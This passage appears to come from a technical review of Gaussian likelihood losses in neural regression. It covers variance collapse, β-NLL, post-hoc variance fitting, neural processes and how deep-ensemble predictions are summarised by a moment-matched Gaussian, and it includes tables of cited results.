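An exponential forecast with mean 1 and the forecast $N(1,1)$ therefore get the same Dawid-Sebastiani score on every outcome. Likewise, networks trained on exponential and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance reach the same minimum NLL, 1.42, but only the network trained on Gaussian noise would have the right 99.9% intervals.

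Users rarely know the minimum NLL, since it depends on the units and on how noisy the outcomes are. To learn about the shape of the outcome distribution, they need another check besides the NLL, such as a PIT histogram, or a comparison with a non-Gaussian model on the same data.

Moment matching is also specific to the log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Meteorologists often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares cumulative probabilities instead of densities. For exponential outcomes with mean 1, the Gaussian with the lowest expected CRPS has a mean of about 0.85 and a variance of about 0.62. A network with Gaussian outputs trained on CRPS would learn the wrong mean and variance for these outcomes, even though CRPS is strictly proper.

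### How the variance distorts learning of the mean

Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) writes out the two derivatives that drive the steps:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial\sigma^2}=\frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

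The first is the error divided by the predicted variance. This weighting is sensible when the variances are right, since a noisy outcome gives less information about the mean. Early in training, though, a large variance often means the network has fitted the mean badly, because the best variance around a wrong mean is the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean (section 2).

Two groups of inputs each have a noise variance of 0.01. In group A the network's mean is off by 3, so its predicted variance settles near 9.01. In group B the mean is off by 0.1, so the predicted variance settles near 0.02. The table gives the average gradient on the mean under three losses.

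| Loss | Group A (mean off by 3) | Group B (mean off by 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 0.33 | 5.0 |
| β-NLL with β = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| β-NLL with β = 1 | 3.0 | 0.10 |

The plain NLL pulls on the mean 15 times more strongly in the group that already fits well. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, call this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) attributes training that stops improving too early to this dynamic, and proposes the β-NLL as a remedy.

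The β-NLL multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. With β = 0 it is the plain NLL, and with β = 1 the mean gets the same gradient as under squared error. "On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks" suggests starting with 0.5. The factor is positive and doesn't depend on the outcome, so the average gradient at each input is still zero at the true mean and variance. A fully flexible network therefore has the same target as under the plain NLL. If the network has to compromise between inputs, β changes which ones it fits best.

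Another remedy changes what the network outputs. It predicts the natural parameters of the Gaussian, $\eta_1=\mu/\sigma^2$ and $\eta_2=-1/(2\sigma^2)$, and the derivatives become

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial\eta_1}=\mu-y,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial\eta_2}=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)-y^2 .$$

These are the differences between the model's averages of $y$ and $y^2$ and their observed values, as in the exponential-family proof. Neither is divided by the variance.

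Bahl and colleagues tested natural parameters on scattering amplitudes, which particle physicists compute to predict collisions. On noise-free data, the ordinary Gaussian NLL gave the most accurate means, followed by squared error and then natural parameters. With 5% noise everywhere, the two Gaussian versions performed similarly and both beat squared error, which doesn't learn a variance. The researchers suspect that natural parameters help only when the noise varies between inputs, which they did not test.

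### Why the variance collapses

A large network can often fit every training point exactly, including the noise. The error $y-\mu$ is then zero, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is $1/(2\sigma^2)$. This is always positive and grows as the variance shrinks, so gradient descent keeps lowering the variance and the training loss falls towards minus infinity. This is the point-mass case from section 3 at every input, because a single outcome has no spread to match.

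Errors on new data do not shrink in the same way. Suppose they have variance 1, but the network has learned to predict a variance of 0.01. Its loss is −1.38 on the training data and 48.6 on new data, where predicting the correct variance would give 1.42.

The usual repair is to multiply all the predicted variances by a single factor $\gamma$, chosen to minimise the NLL on held-out examples, which the network did not train on. The best $\gamma$ is the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance on these examples, and using it lowers the held-out NLL by $\tfrac12(\gamma-1-\log\gamma)$. After rescaling, the ratio averages 1 on the held-out examples, which training guaranteed only for the training set.

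### Fitting the variance afterwards

If the variance disturbs the mean, one can also train them separately. Stirn and colleagues' "faithful" method trains the mean by squared error and stops the variance loss from changing the layers that the two outputs share. *CAAL* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise to predict properties of atmospheric particles. The variance loss changes the shared layers, with a weight of 0.1, but not the part of the network that outputs the mean.

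Fitting the variance separately, on the last layer of a network trained only to predict the mean, can also fail. Suppose the mean depends only on one input feature and the noise only on another. Training for the mean does nothing to preserve the second feature, so the last layer may not contain the information needed to predict the variance.

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, tested a method designed to avoid both problems. They trained an ordinary network to predict the mean and froze it. Then, on held-out data, they used the Gaussian NLL to fit a linear formula for each layer that predicts the variance from that layer's internal values. The final prediction averages the resulting Gaussians, which share a mean but have different variances, so it is not a single Gaussian.

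They compared this post-hoc method with four ways of training mean and variance together (the plain NLL, natural parameters, the β-NLL and the faithful method). The networks predicted ten molecular properties from the QM9 data set, people's ages from photographs, Californian house prices and the release years of songs. They rescaled the variances of all the jointly trained networks on the same held-out data. The table gives the test NLL for some of the targets, where lower is better.

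| Target | Plain NLL, before rescaling | Plain NLL, after | β-NLL, before rescaling | β-NLL, after | Post-hoc variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital energy (HOMO), QM9 | 281 | −1.94 | 62.0 | −1.92 | −1.96 |
| Internal energy at 0 K, QM9 | 28.5 | −2.93 | 30.1 | −2.86 | −3.46 |
| Zero-point energy, QM9 | −4.49 | −4.81 | −4.38 | −4.95 | −4.97 |
| Age from a photograph | 27.4 | 3.37 | 12.1 | 3.32 | 3.25 |
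| House price | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Song release year | 3.43 | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Before rescaling, most of the molecular and age models were unusable as forecasts. For the age model trained with the plain NLL, rescaling lowered the NLL from 27.4 to 3.37. This implies a $\gamma$ of about 53, so the model's standard deviations were roughly seven times too small. None of the training remedies prevented this variance collapse on these data. The house-price and song models avoided it because their training stopped before they had memorised the data.

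Scaling the variances by a single factor helps so much because, in many cases, the inputs with the largest predicted variance still tended to have the largest errors even after the variances collapsed. The exceptions were four of the molecular energies, where the jointly trained networks predicted nearly constant variances and the post-hoc method gained the most. On the house prices, the β-NLL did better.

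The jointly trained networks predicted the mean about as accurately as those trained on squared error. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that earlier reports of poor means came from stopping training when the validation NLL was lowest, before the mean had finished improving. In their experiments, the main problem with the Gaussian loss was the scale of the variance.

With only 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, the post-hoc method beat the rescaled alternatives on one QM9 energy. It also worked on two large chemistry models without retraining them. For one of them, UMA, it gave an NLL of −1.36, compared with 0.29 for a constant variance.

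Even after rescaling, the intervals were not right at every level. This table gives the average coverage over all 13 targets.

| Method | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 85.8% | 89.0% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Plain NLL, rescaled | 89.3% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 98.0% |
| β-NLL, rescaled | 88.5% | 93.3% | 95.7% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc variance | 88.6% | 94.3% | 96.8% | 98.8% |

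With the plain NLL, the narrow intervals contain too many of the outcomes, the 95% interval is nearly right, and the 99% interval misses twice as many as it should. The same pattern appeared in Section 4 when a Gaussian replaced a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance. The noise itself may have heavy tails, or the network may overestimate the variance for some inputs and underestimate it for others. Both produce this pattern in coverage averaged over all inputs, so average coverage can't distinguish them.

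A variance fitted around a fixed mean includes the mean's errors as well as the noise in the data, as in section 2. A prediction interval should reflect that total, but the total is not a clean estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the noise alone.

### Predicting whole functions

The same loss can train a network to predict many outputs and their correlations. The Gaussian neural process of Bruinsma and colleagues takes a small data set as input and returns a mean and a full covariance matrix for the function's values at any new points. Its training objective is the averaged KL divergence from section 3, so the ideal output is the moment-matched Gaussian process.

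They compared it with three related networks on artificial one-dimensional functions. The ConvCNP also predicts Gaussians, but without correlations. The ConvNP can produce non-Gaussian predictions using a hidden random variable. The third, the attentive neural process, scored lower than the ConvNP on every task, so the table omits it. The table gives log-likelihoods, so higher is better. The true answer is available only for the first three tasks, where the functions come from a Gaussian process.

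| Task | True answer | Gaussian neural process | ConvCNP | ConvNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth Gaussian process | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.80 | −0.46 |
| Rougher Gaussian process (Matérn) | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.95 | −0.67 |
| Weakly periodic Gaussian process | −0.32 | −0.47 | −1.20 | −1.02 |
| Sawtooth waves | – | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.20 |
| Mixture (strongly non-Gaussian) | – | 0.10 | −0.93 | −0.50 |

On the first two tasks, the Gaussian neural process essentially reached the best possible score. The ConvCNP, which predicts without correlations, also reached the best score possible under that restriction. For the smooth process, the true predictions with their correlations removed score −0.81, and the ConvCNP scored −0.80. Dropping the correlations therefore lowered the score by about 1.5, far more than any failure of training did.

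The results for sawtooth waves show that a Gaussian can be a poor choice even with the right moments. The network's learned covariance function matched the true one, yet the ConvNP scored 0.78 higher than the network. The ConvCNP, whose predictions are a special case of correlated Gaussians, scored 0.55, which is 0.13 higher than the network. The best correlated Gaussian must score at least that much, so at least 0.13 of the gap between the network and the ConvNP comes from imperfect training or the network's design rather than from the restriction to Gaussians.

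The mixture task gave the opposite result, with the Gaussian neural process, which has an exact loss, winning by 0.60. A non-Gaussian model can in principle fit such functions better, but the ConvNP's hidden variable makes its exact likelihood intractable, which complicates training. On the sawtooth and mixture tasks, the Gaussian neural process took about six times as long per pass through the data as the other models.

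### What one network for every data set costs

Neural processes are an example of amortised prediction, in which a single network learns to make predictions for any data set without further fitting. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the right mean and variance for every data set. Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, examined how far a common design falls short of this when the data come from a known Gaussian process. This design turns each observation into a list of features, averages the lists and computes its prediction from the average.

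The most persistent problem is that the network's predicted variance changes with the observed values. In exact Gaussian process prediction, the variance at a new point depends on the locations of the observations and not on their values, but the averaged features mix the two. Young trained a network and redrew the values while keeping the locations fixed. The predicted variance should have stayed constant, but it fluctuated from draw to draw, and the variance of these fluctuations stayed near 0.21 whether there were 5 observations or 1,000. The small part due to measurement noise shrank from 0.015 to 0.0008.

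Averaging also discards information about the locations. In Young's simplest example, observations at 0.10 and 0.90 have the same average feature, zero, as observations at 0.45 and 0.55. The network must therefore produce the same output for both pairs, although the exact variance of the hidden quantity is 0.30 for the spread-out pair and 0.94 for the clustered pair. Averaging the products of features as well largely solves this. With 500 observations, it cut the KL divergence from 0.0014 to 0.00003.

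The last source of error is that a summary of fixed size can't describe every arrangement of observations. This error falls very quickly as the summary grows when the functions are smooth, and much more slowly when they are rough.

Young recommends computing the variance from the locations alone, but only for data from one known Gaussian process. If the smoothness or scale of the functions varies between data sets, the observed values help reveal it, so the correct variance depends on them. Young's proofs cover a simplified network and give upper limits on the error, so the sizes of the three drawbacks in other designs are uncertain.

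### Estimating parameters from simulations

Scientists often have a simulator that turns parameters $\theta$, such as the masses of two black holes, into data $X$, and want to infer $\theta$ from $X$. They can draw parameters from a prior distribution, simulate data for each draw and train a network to predict the parameters from the data. The parameters now play the part of $y$. Makinen and colleagues use a network that outputs an estimate $\hat\theta(X)$ and a positive-definite matrix $F(X)$, with the loss

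$$\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\mathsf T}F\,(\theta-\hat\theta)-\tfrac12\log\det F .$$

This is the Gaussian NLL without its constant, with $F$ as the inverse covariance. By the identity above, the best network returns the mean of the posterior $p(\theta|X)$ as $\hat\theta$ and its inverse covariance as $F$. Variance collapse is easier to avoid here than with fixed data sets, because the simulator can supply fresh examples. Researchers can also check coverage directly, since they know the parameters behind every simulation.

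Makinen and colleagues instead use $F$ as an estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes with the parameters. For a single parameter, the Fisher information is the average, over data simulated at $\theta$, of minus the second derivative of $\log p(X|\theta)$. Its inverse is a common approximation to the variance of a parameter estimate. The inverse of the posterior covariance approaches the Fisher information when there are many independent observations and the posterior narrows to a single Gaussian peak, but in general the two differ.

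The prior is one reason the posterior variance can differ from the inverse Fisher information. Suppose $\theta$ has the prior $N(0,1)$ and we measure it once with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior variance is 1/2, but the inverse Fisher information is 1, because the Fisher information does not include the prior. With 100 measurements, the two are 1/101 and 1/100, which are nearly equal.

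The shape of the posterior can cause a much larger difference that more data does not remove. Suppose the simulator returns $\theta^2$ plus noise of variance 1, the prior is uniform between −5 and 5, and the observed value is 9. The posterior has two narrow peaks, near −3 and 3, and the network correctly returns a mean of 0 and a variance of about 8.9. The inverse Fisher information at $\theta=3$ is 1/36, or about 0.03. With 100 such measurements averaging 9, it would fall to 0.0003, but the posterior variance would stay near 9 because measurements of $\theta^2$ cannot determine the sign of $\theta$.

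Makinen and colleagues acknowledge the gap for strongly non-Gaussian problems and the difficulty with several peaks. They argue that their method can still use the posterior covariance because it transforms like the inverse Fisher information under a change of parameters. This rule is exact only for linear changes. In the example, $\eta=\theta^2$ has a posterior variance of about 1, but applying the rule at $\theta=3$ gives about 320.

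## What happens when an ensemble's predictions are summarised by one Gaussian?

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts usually make slightly different predictions, and the differences tend to grow on inputs unlike the training data. A single network gives no sign of this. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned the differences into error bars. They trained five networks on the full training set with the Gaussian NLL, varying only the starting weights and the order of the examples. To make a prediction, they averaged the five densities. For $M$ networks, or members, this gives the mixture

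$$p_{\text{ens}}(y|x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}N\big(y;\mu_m(x),\sigma_m^2(x)\big).$$

A mixture of Gaussians is usually not Gaussian, and its quantiles have no simple formula. To make calculation easier, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replaced the mixture with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. By the result in section 2, this Gaussian is the closest to the mixture in forward KL. But the mixture is only a forecast, so a Gaussian close to it may still predict the real outcomes poorly.

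Researchers still summarise an ensemble's predictions with one Gaussian. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) does this for ensembles whose members share most of their weights to save computation.

### Two sources of variance

The mean of the mixture, $\mu_*$, is the average of the member means. The variance is the average of $y^2$ minus $\mu_*^2$, and member $m$ contributes $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$ to the average of $y^2$. Hence

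$$\sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_m(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2)-\mu_*^2=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\bar\sigma^2}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{D}.$$

The first part, $\bar\sigma^2$, is the average of the members' variances, and the second part, $D$, is the variance of their means. Suppose five networks predict journey times of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 minutes, each with variance 4. The summary Gaussian has mean 22 and variance $4+2=6$.

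Researchers usually treat the first part as aleatoric uncertainty, the noise described in section 5. They call the second part epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and should shrink with more data. These labels are approximate because a member's variance can also cover errors in its own mean, as in section 5, and $D$ misses any error that all the members share.

With several outputs, the same formula holds for covariance matrices, so the summary can contain correlations that no member predicted. If one member predicts means of $(-1,-1)$, another predicts $(1,1)$, and both treat the outputs as independent with variance 1, the summary has variances of 2 and a correlation of 0.5.

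*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) explains why $D$ may be too small. Bayesian inference would average over all plausible settings of the weights, but an ensemble uses only a few and ignores the many nearby settings that would also fit the data. Hoffmann and Elster put a narrow Gaussian around each member's last-layer weights, which adds a term to the epistemic part. This term makes little difference to the total when noise dominates, but it can matter for the uncertainty of the underlying curve.

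### Leaving out one of the parts

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) also considers a simpler summary, $N(\mu_*,\bar\sigma^2)$, whose variance is just the average member variance. It is a poor approximation when the members disagree. Suppose two members predict $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$, whose mixture is the two-peaked distribution from earlier sections. The full summary is $N(0,10)$ and the simpler one is $N(0,1)$. If outcomes follow the mixture, the 90% interval of $N(0,10)$ covers about 99% of them and that of $N(0,1)$ about 9%.

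Leaving out the member variances can be just as bad. In 2016, a common shortcut was to train several networks on squared error, with no variance output, and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this in their paper that year with five networks that predicted the release years of songs. The 80% intervals contained only 20% of the outcomes. If the errors were roughly Gaussian, the ensemble's standard deviation was about a fifth of what it should have been. An ensemble whose members learned their own variances was close to calibrated on the same data.

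They also compared the test NLL on standard benchmarks, where lower is better. Here are some of the results:

| Data set | Squared error, 5 networks | Squared error, 10 networks | One network with a learned variance | Five networks with learned variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete strength | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Power plant output | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
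| Protein structure | 40.98 | 25.73 | 2.87 | 2.83 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 |

A single network with a learned variance beat ten networks without one on every data set in the table except naval propulsion. Prediction errors there were so small that they rounded to zero, so there was probably little noise to account for. Learning the variance helped much more than going from one to five networks with learned variances.

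The shortcut is still common in some fields. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, report that most studies that map forest biomass measure uncertainty with either an overall error or the variance across an ensemble.

### Is the sum the right size?

Adding the two parts gives the correct variance of the mixture, but the variance a user needs is the average squared error of $\mu_*$. An exact identity connects the two. For any outcome $y$,

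$$\frac1M\sum_m(y-\mu_m)^2=(y-\mu_*)^2+D .$$

The left side is the members' average squared error, and the ensemble mean's squared error is smaller by exactly $D$.

Suppose each member's variance matches its own squared error on new data. The members' average squared error is then $\bar\sigma^2$, and the squared error of the ensemble mean is $\bar\sigma^2-D$. But the summary's variance is $\bar\sigma^2+D$, which is too large by $2D$. For example, if $\bar\sigma^2=1$ and $D=0.25$, the squared error is 0.75 and the summary's variance is 1.25. If the errors are Gaussian, the summary's 90% intervals cover about 97% of outcomes.

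The summed variance $\bar\sigma^2+D$ matches the ensemble mean's squared error when the members' average squared error is $\bar\sigma^2+2D$. This happens in a large ensemble if the member variances cover only the noise and the true function differs from each member about as much as the members differ from one another. Let $V$ be the variance of the means over all the networks that training could have produced. With five members, $D$ is on average $0.8V$, while the ensemble mean's squared error beyond the noise is on average $1.2V$. A small ensemble can therefore be slightly overconfident even under these conditions.

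These formulas fit two practical findings. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard in independent benchmarks, but adds that their apparent advantage narrows once the individual members are calibrated. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) notes that averaging probabilities is known to make forecasts underconfident, and instead averages the quantiles of ten trained copies of each network.

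For Gaussian members, averaging quantiles gives a Gaussian whose mean is $\mu_*$ and whose standard deviation is the average of the members' standard deviations. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) points out that this forecast has the same mean as the mixture and never a larger variance. In the example with $\bar\sigma^2=1$ and $D=0.25$, if the two members had equal variances, averaging quantiles would give a variance of 1, which is closer to the required 0.75 than the moment-matched 1.25. But for the members centred at −3 and 3, it gives $N(0,1)$, with the 9% coverage found above. Whether quantile averaging or moment matching is better depends on whether the members' variances already include the errors that their disagreement reveals.

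### How the summary overstates entropy

Variance is one way to measure uncertainty, and entropy is another. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, set out the two decompositions side by side. For an ensemble, the entropy version is

$$h(p_{\text{ens}})=\frac1M\sum_m h(p_m)+I .$$

The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part, $I$, is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member. If exactly one member is right, and each is equally likely to be, $I$ is the information we expect the outcome to give us about which one it is. It is zero when all the members make the same forecast.

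The entropy of the mixture has no exact formula, but the entropy of the matched Gaussian does, so it is tempting to use the second in place of the first. The two differ by the negentropy of the mixture, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ens}}\,\|\,N_*)$, where $N_*=N(\mu_*,\sigma_*^2)$ is the matched Gaussian. The members are Gaussian, so their own entropies are exact. When we subtract them, the whole overstatement ends up in the epistemic part:

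$$h(N_*)-\frac1M\sum_m h(p_m)=\frac12\Big[\log\sigma_*^2-\frac1M\sum_m\log\sigma_m^2\Big]=I+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ens}}\,\|\,N_*).$$

In the earlier example, the members $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$ each have an entropy of 1.42 nats. Their mixture has an entropy of 2.11 nats, so the outcome carries 0.69 nats of information about which member is right. Using the matched Gaussian's entropy of 2.57 nats instead would give 1.15 nats, which is too high by the 0.46 nats from section 2.

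With two members, $I$ cannot be 1.15 nats. The mixture's density at any outcome is at least $1/M$ times the density under the right member, so its log loss is at most $\log M$ nats higher than that member's. The average excess is exactly $I$, so $I$ is at most $\log M$, which is 0.69 nats for two members and 1.61 for five. The matched Gaussian's estimate has no such limit. If the members have equal variances, the estimate is $\tfrac12\log(1+D/\bar\sigma^2)$, which exceeds $\log M$ when $D$ is more than $M^2-1$ times the member variance.

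The table shows how the overstatement grows for two members with equal variances.

| Distance between the means, in member standard deviations | $D$ as a share of total variance | Information about the right member (nats) | Value from the matched Gaussian (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.337 | 0.347 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.69 | 2.31 |

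The summary does little harm while the two means are within about two standard deviations of each other, because the mixture then has a single peak and is close to Gaussian. Beyond that, the mixture splits into two peaks and the overstatement grows quickly.

The members' variances have to agree as well. If two members both predict a mean of 0 but one has variance 1 and the other variance 9, then $D$ is zero and the variance decomposition shows no epistemic uncertainty. Their forecasts still differ, and an outcome carries on average 0.19 nats of information about which member is right. The matched Gaussian gives an estimate of 0.26 nats. Guilhoto and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the members are themselves mixtures with the same mean and variance but peaks in different places, and the variance decomposition doesn't show that disagreement either.

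They propose a score that can underestimate $I$ but never overestimate it. The score subtracts an upper bound on the members' entropies from a lower bound on the entropy of the mixture. For the members centred at −3 and 3, it gives 0.54 nats. They used it for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which inputs to collect outcomes for next. On three problems with multi-peaked outcomes, it matched or beat all four alternatives they tested, including choosing the inputs with the largest predictive variance.

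### A case for the larger number

One can also defend the figure of 1.15 nats. The limit of $\log M$ comes from treating the members as the only candidates, but in practice two trained networks are a small sample from a large range of plausible networks.

Suppose the plausible means follow $N(0,9)$ and the noise has variance 1. The predictive distribution is then exactly $N(0,10)$, and the mutual information between the outcome and the true mean is $\tfrac12\log10=1.15$ nats. Two ensemble members with means −3 and 3 would be a typical sample from $N(0,9)$, but their mixture would understate this information. The mixture would also misrepresent the forecast, since the gap between its peaks would be an accident of training only two networks.

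The matched Gaussian overstates the uncertainty of the ensemble as trained, but it may better describe the full range of plausible predictions, which the trained networks only sample. This argument assumes that the plausible predictions have a roughly bell-shaped spread. If the data leave two separate explanations, such as a vehicle turning left or right, training more networks would add predictions around both peaks and leave the gap between them empty.

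It is also debatable whether entropy should be split this way. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) lists several settings in which the usual entropy measures behave incoherently, and questions whether total uncertainty is a sum of two parts.

### Does the overstatement change decisions?

Fishkov and colleagues compared many measures of uncertainty, some computed from the mixture and some from a single Gaussian. They trained ensembles of ten networks with Gaussian outputs. In one test, selective prediction, they used seven image tasks, such as counting dots or estimating how much of a street scene is sky. They rejected up to half of the predictions, most uncertain first, and measured how far the error of the rest fell. In another test, they trained networks to read four-digit numbers and checked whether uncertainty was higher for unfamiliar images,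 such as photographs or pictures of clothing.

The table gives average results for measures based on the CRPS, the score from section 5 that compares cumulative probabilities. The CRPS has an exact formula for mixtures, which allows a clean comparison. Spread is the uncertainty of the combined forecast, and disagreement is the divergence between the combined forecast and the members. For selective prediction, lower is better. For unfamiliar images, the number is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so higher is better and 0.5 is chance.

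| Measure | Combined forecast | Selective prediction | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Mixture | 0.327 | 0.777 |
| Spread | Matched Gaussian | 0.327 | 0.777 |
| Spread | Gaussian with average member variance | 0.357 | 0.714 |
| Disagreement | Mixture | 0.339 | 0.825 |
| Disagreement | Matched Gaussian | 0.340 | 0.825 |
| Disagreement | Gaussian with average member variance | 0.341 | 0.825 |

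Replacing the mixture with the matched Gaussian made almost no difference to either task. Dropping the variance of the member means hurt the measures of spread, because they then ignored disagreement between members. Measures of disagreement were best at detecting unfamiliar images. For selective prediction, Fishkov and colleagues recommend a measure that combines noise and disagreement, which scored 0.318 (lower is better). Disagreement measured by log loss scored much worse, at about 0.40, with or without the Gaussian replacement.

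These tests depend only on how a measure ranks inputs. An overstatement that grows steadily with disagreement barely changes the ranking, so the results don't show that the values are accurate. Accurate values matter to an engineer who sends a case to a human whenever epistemic uncertainty exceeds a fixed number of nats, or who wants to know whether noise or ignorance accounts for most of the uncertainty.

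Summarising an ensemble with one Gaussian could also affect which data are collected when those data are hard to obtain and a score ranks the candidates. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) uses the matched Gaussian to derive such a score for models of the forces between atoms. The score is meant to be the mutual information, but it also includes the KL divergence from the mixture to that Gaussian, so it favours inputs where the members' predictions split into distant groups.

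### When the members barely disagree

If an ensemble's members make nearly the same forecast, summarising them with one Gaussian loses almost nothing, but the ensemble also adds little uncertainty to that of a single network. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found this in networks for graph-structured data, such as molecules and road maps.

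They trained ensembles of five models on eight data sets, four of them regression tasks. The table shows results for three of the regression tasks, each averaged over ten runs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed coverage over all interval levels, scaled so that the worst possible value is 1. Lower is better in every column.

| Data set | Model | NLL | Calibration error | Root mean squared error |
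|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artnetviews | One network | 0.993 | 0.033 | 1.113 |
| Artnetviews | Ensemble | 0.958 | 0.009 | 1.086 |
| Chameleon | One network | 0.868 | 0.137 | 1.215 |
| Chameleon | Ensemble | 0.749 | 0.266 | 1.132 |
| 5% of QM9 (molecules) | One network | 0.833 | 0.568 | 0.384 |
| 5% of QM9 (molecules) | Ensemble | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.362 |

The ensemble improved the NLL and the point predictions on all three datasets but worsened calibration on two. To find the source of the better NLL, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble mean and replaced the ensemble variance, first with the variance of one randomly chosen member and then with the average member variance. On Artnetviews and QM9, the NLL was nearly the same as for the full ensemble, so almost all of the gain came from the more accurate mean. On Chameleon, where the members disagreed more, the variance of the members' means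 contributed somewhat more.

Averaging an ensemble's predictions can improve the mean but make calibration worse. If a single network's intervals are already too wide, averaging reduces the errors but leaves the intervals about as wide as before, or widens them by $D$.

Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement between members partly to nodes exchanging values with their neighbours, which makes predictions similar at neighbouring nodes. All the members also fit the labelled nodes, so their predictions can't differ much at the unlabelled nodes nearby. They prove an upper limit on the total variance of the member means, which depends on how smooth the predictions are and how well the labelled nodes connect to the rest.

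On a fourth regression task, predicting traffic speeds on a road network, the ensemble's NLL was 2.39, only slightly better than a single network's 2.51. A constant Gaussian fitted to the training speeds did much better, at 1.37, even though the ensemble's point predictions were more accurate. A Gaussian process designed for graphs reached 0.98.

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, found an even larger failure on artificial data. They trained five networks on 100,000 points from a curve with a little Gaussian noise, leaving out the middle 30% of the input range, and summarised the five with one Gaussian. On test data from the whole range, the NLL was 36.4, compared with −1.59 for the true distribution. A Gaussian is exactly the right shape for these data outside the gap, but inside it the members' variances and their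 disagreement were together far too small to account for the errors.

In a second experiment, each outcome was drawn at random from one of two curves. The ensemble's NLL was 0.81, compared with −0.79 for the true distribution. This gap arose because each member could predict only one Gaussian, not because the ensemble's predictions were then summarised by one. The best possible Gaussian at every input would have an expected NLL of about 0.78, so the ensemble came close to the limit for any Gaussian forecast. If each network had been able to predict two peaks, the summary could have raised the NLL much more.

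## What happens when the approximation is repeated across layers or time steps?

The previous sections replaced a distribution with a Gaussian once, at the end of a calculation. Many methods do this at every layer or time step and use each Gaussian as the input to the next. The first Gaussian has the exact mean and variance but the wrong shape, and the next nonlinear function turns that error in shape into errors in the mean and variance.

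Suppose $x$ is a standard Gaussian and we square it three times, replacing the result with its moment-matched Gaussian after each step.

| Quantity | True mean | True variance | Mean with repeated replacement | Variance with repeated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $x^4$ | 3 | 96 | 3 | 16 |
| $x^8$ | 105 | 2,016,000 | 25 | 1,088 |

Suppose we square a standard normal variable three times, replacing each result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance before the next squaring. The mean after the second squaring is still right because the replacement preserves averages of quadratic functions. The variance depends on the average fourth power, which the replacement changes, so it is six times too small. The third squaring starts from this wrong variance, so its mean is wrong too, and its standard deviation comes out as 33 when the true value is about 1,420.

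The best Gaussian for $x^8$ is $N(105,\ 2{,}016{,}000)$, but replacing the distribution with its best Gaussian at every step gives $N(25,\ 1{,}088)$. By the identity in section 2, the KL divergence from $x^8$ to this second Gaussian is the negentropy of $x^8$ plus the divergence between the two Gaussians.

### Propagating a Gaussian through a neural network

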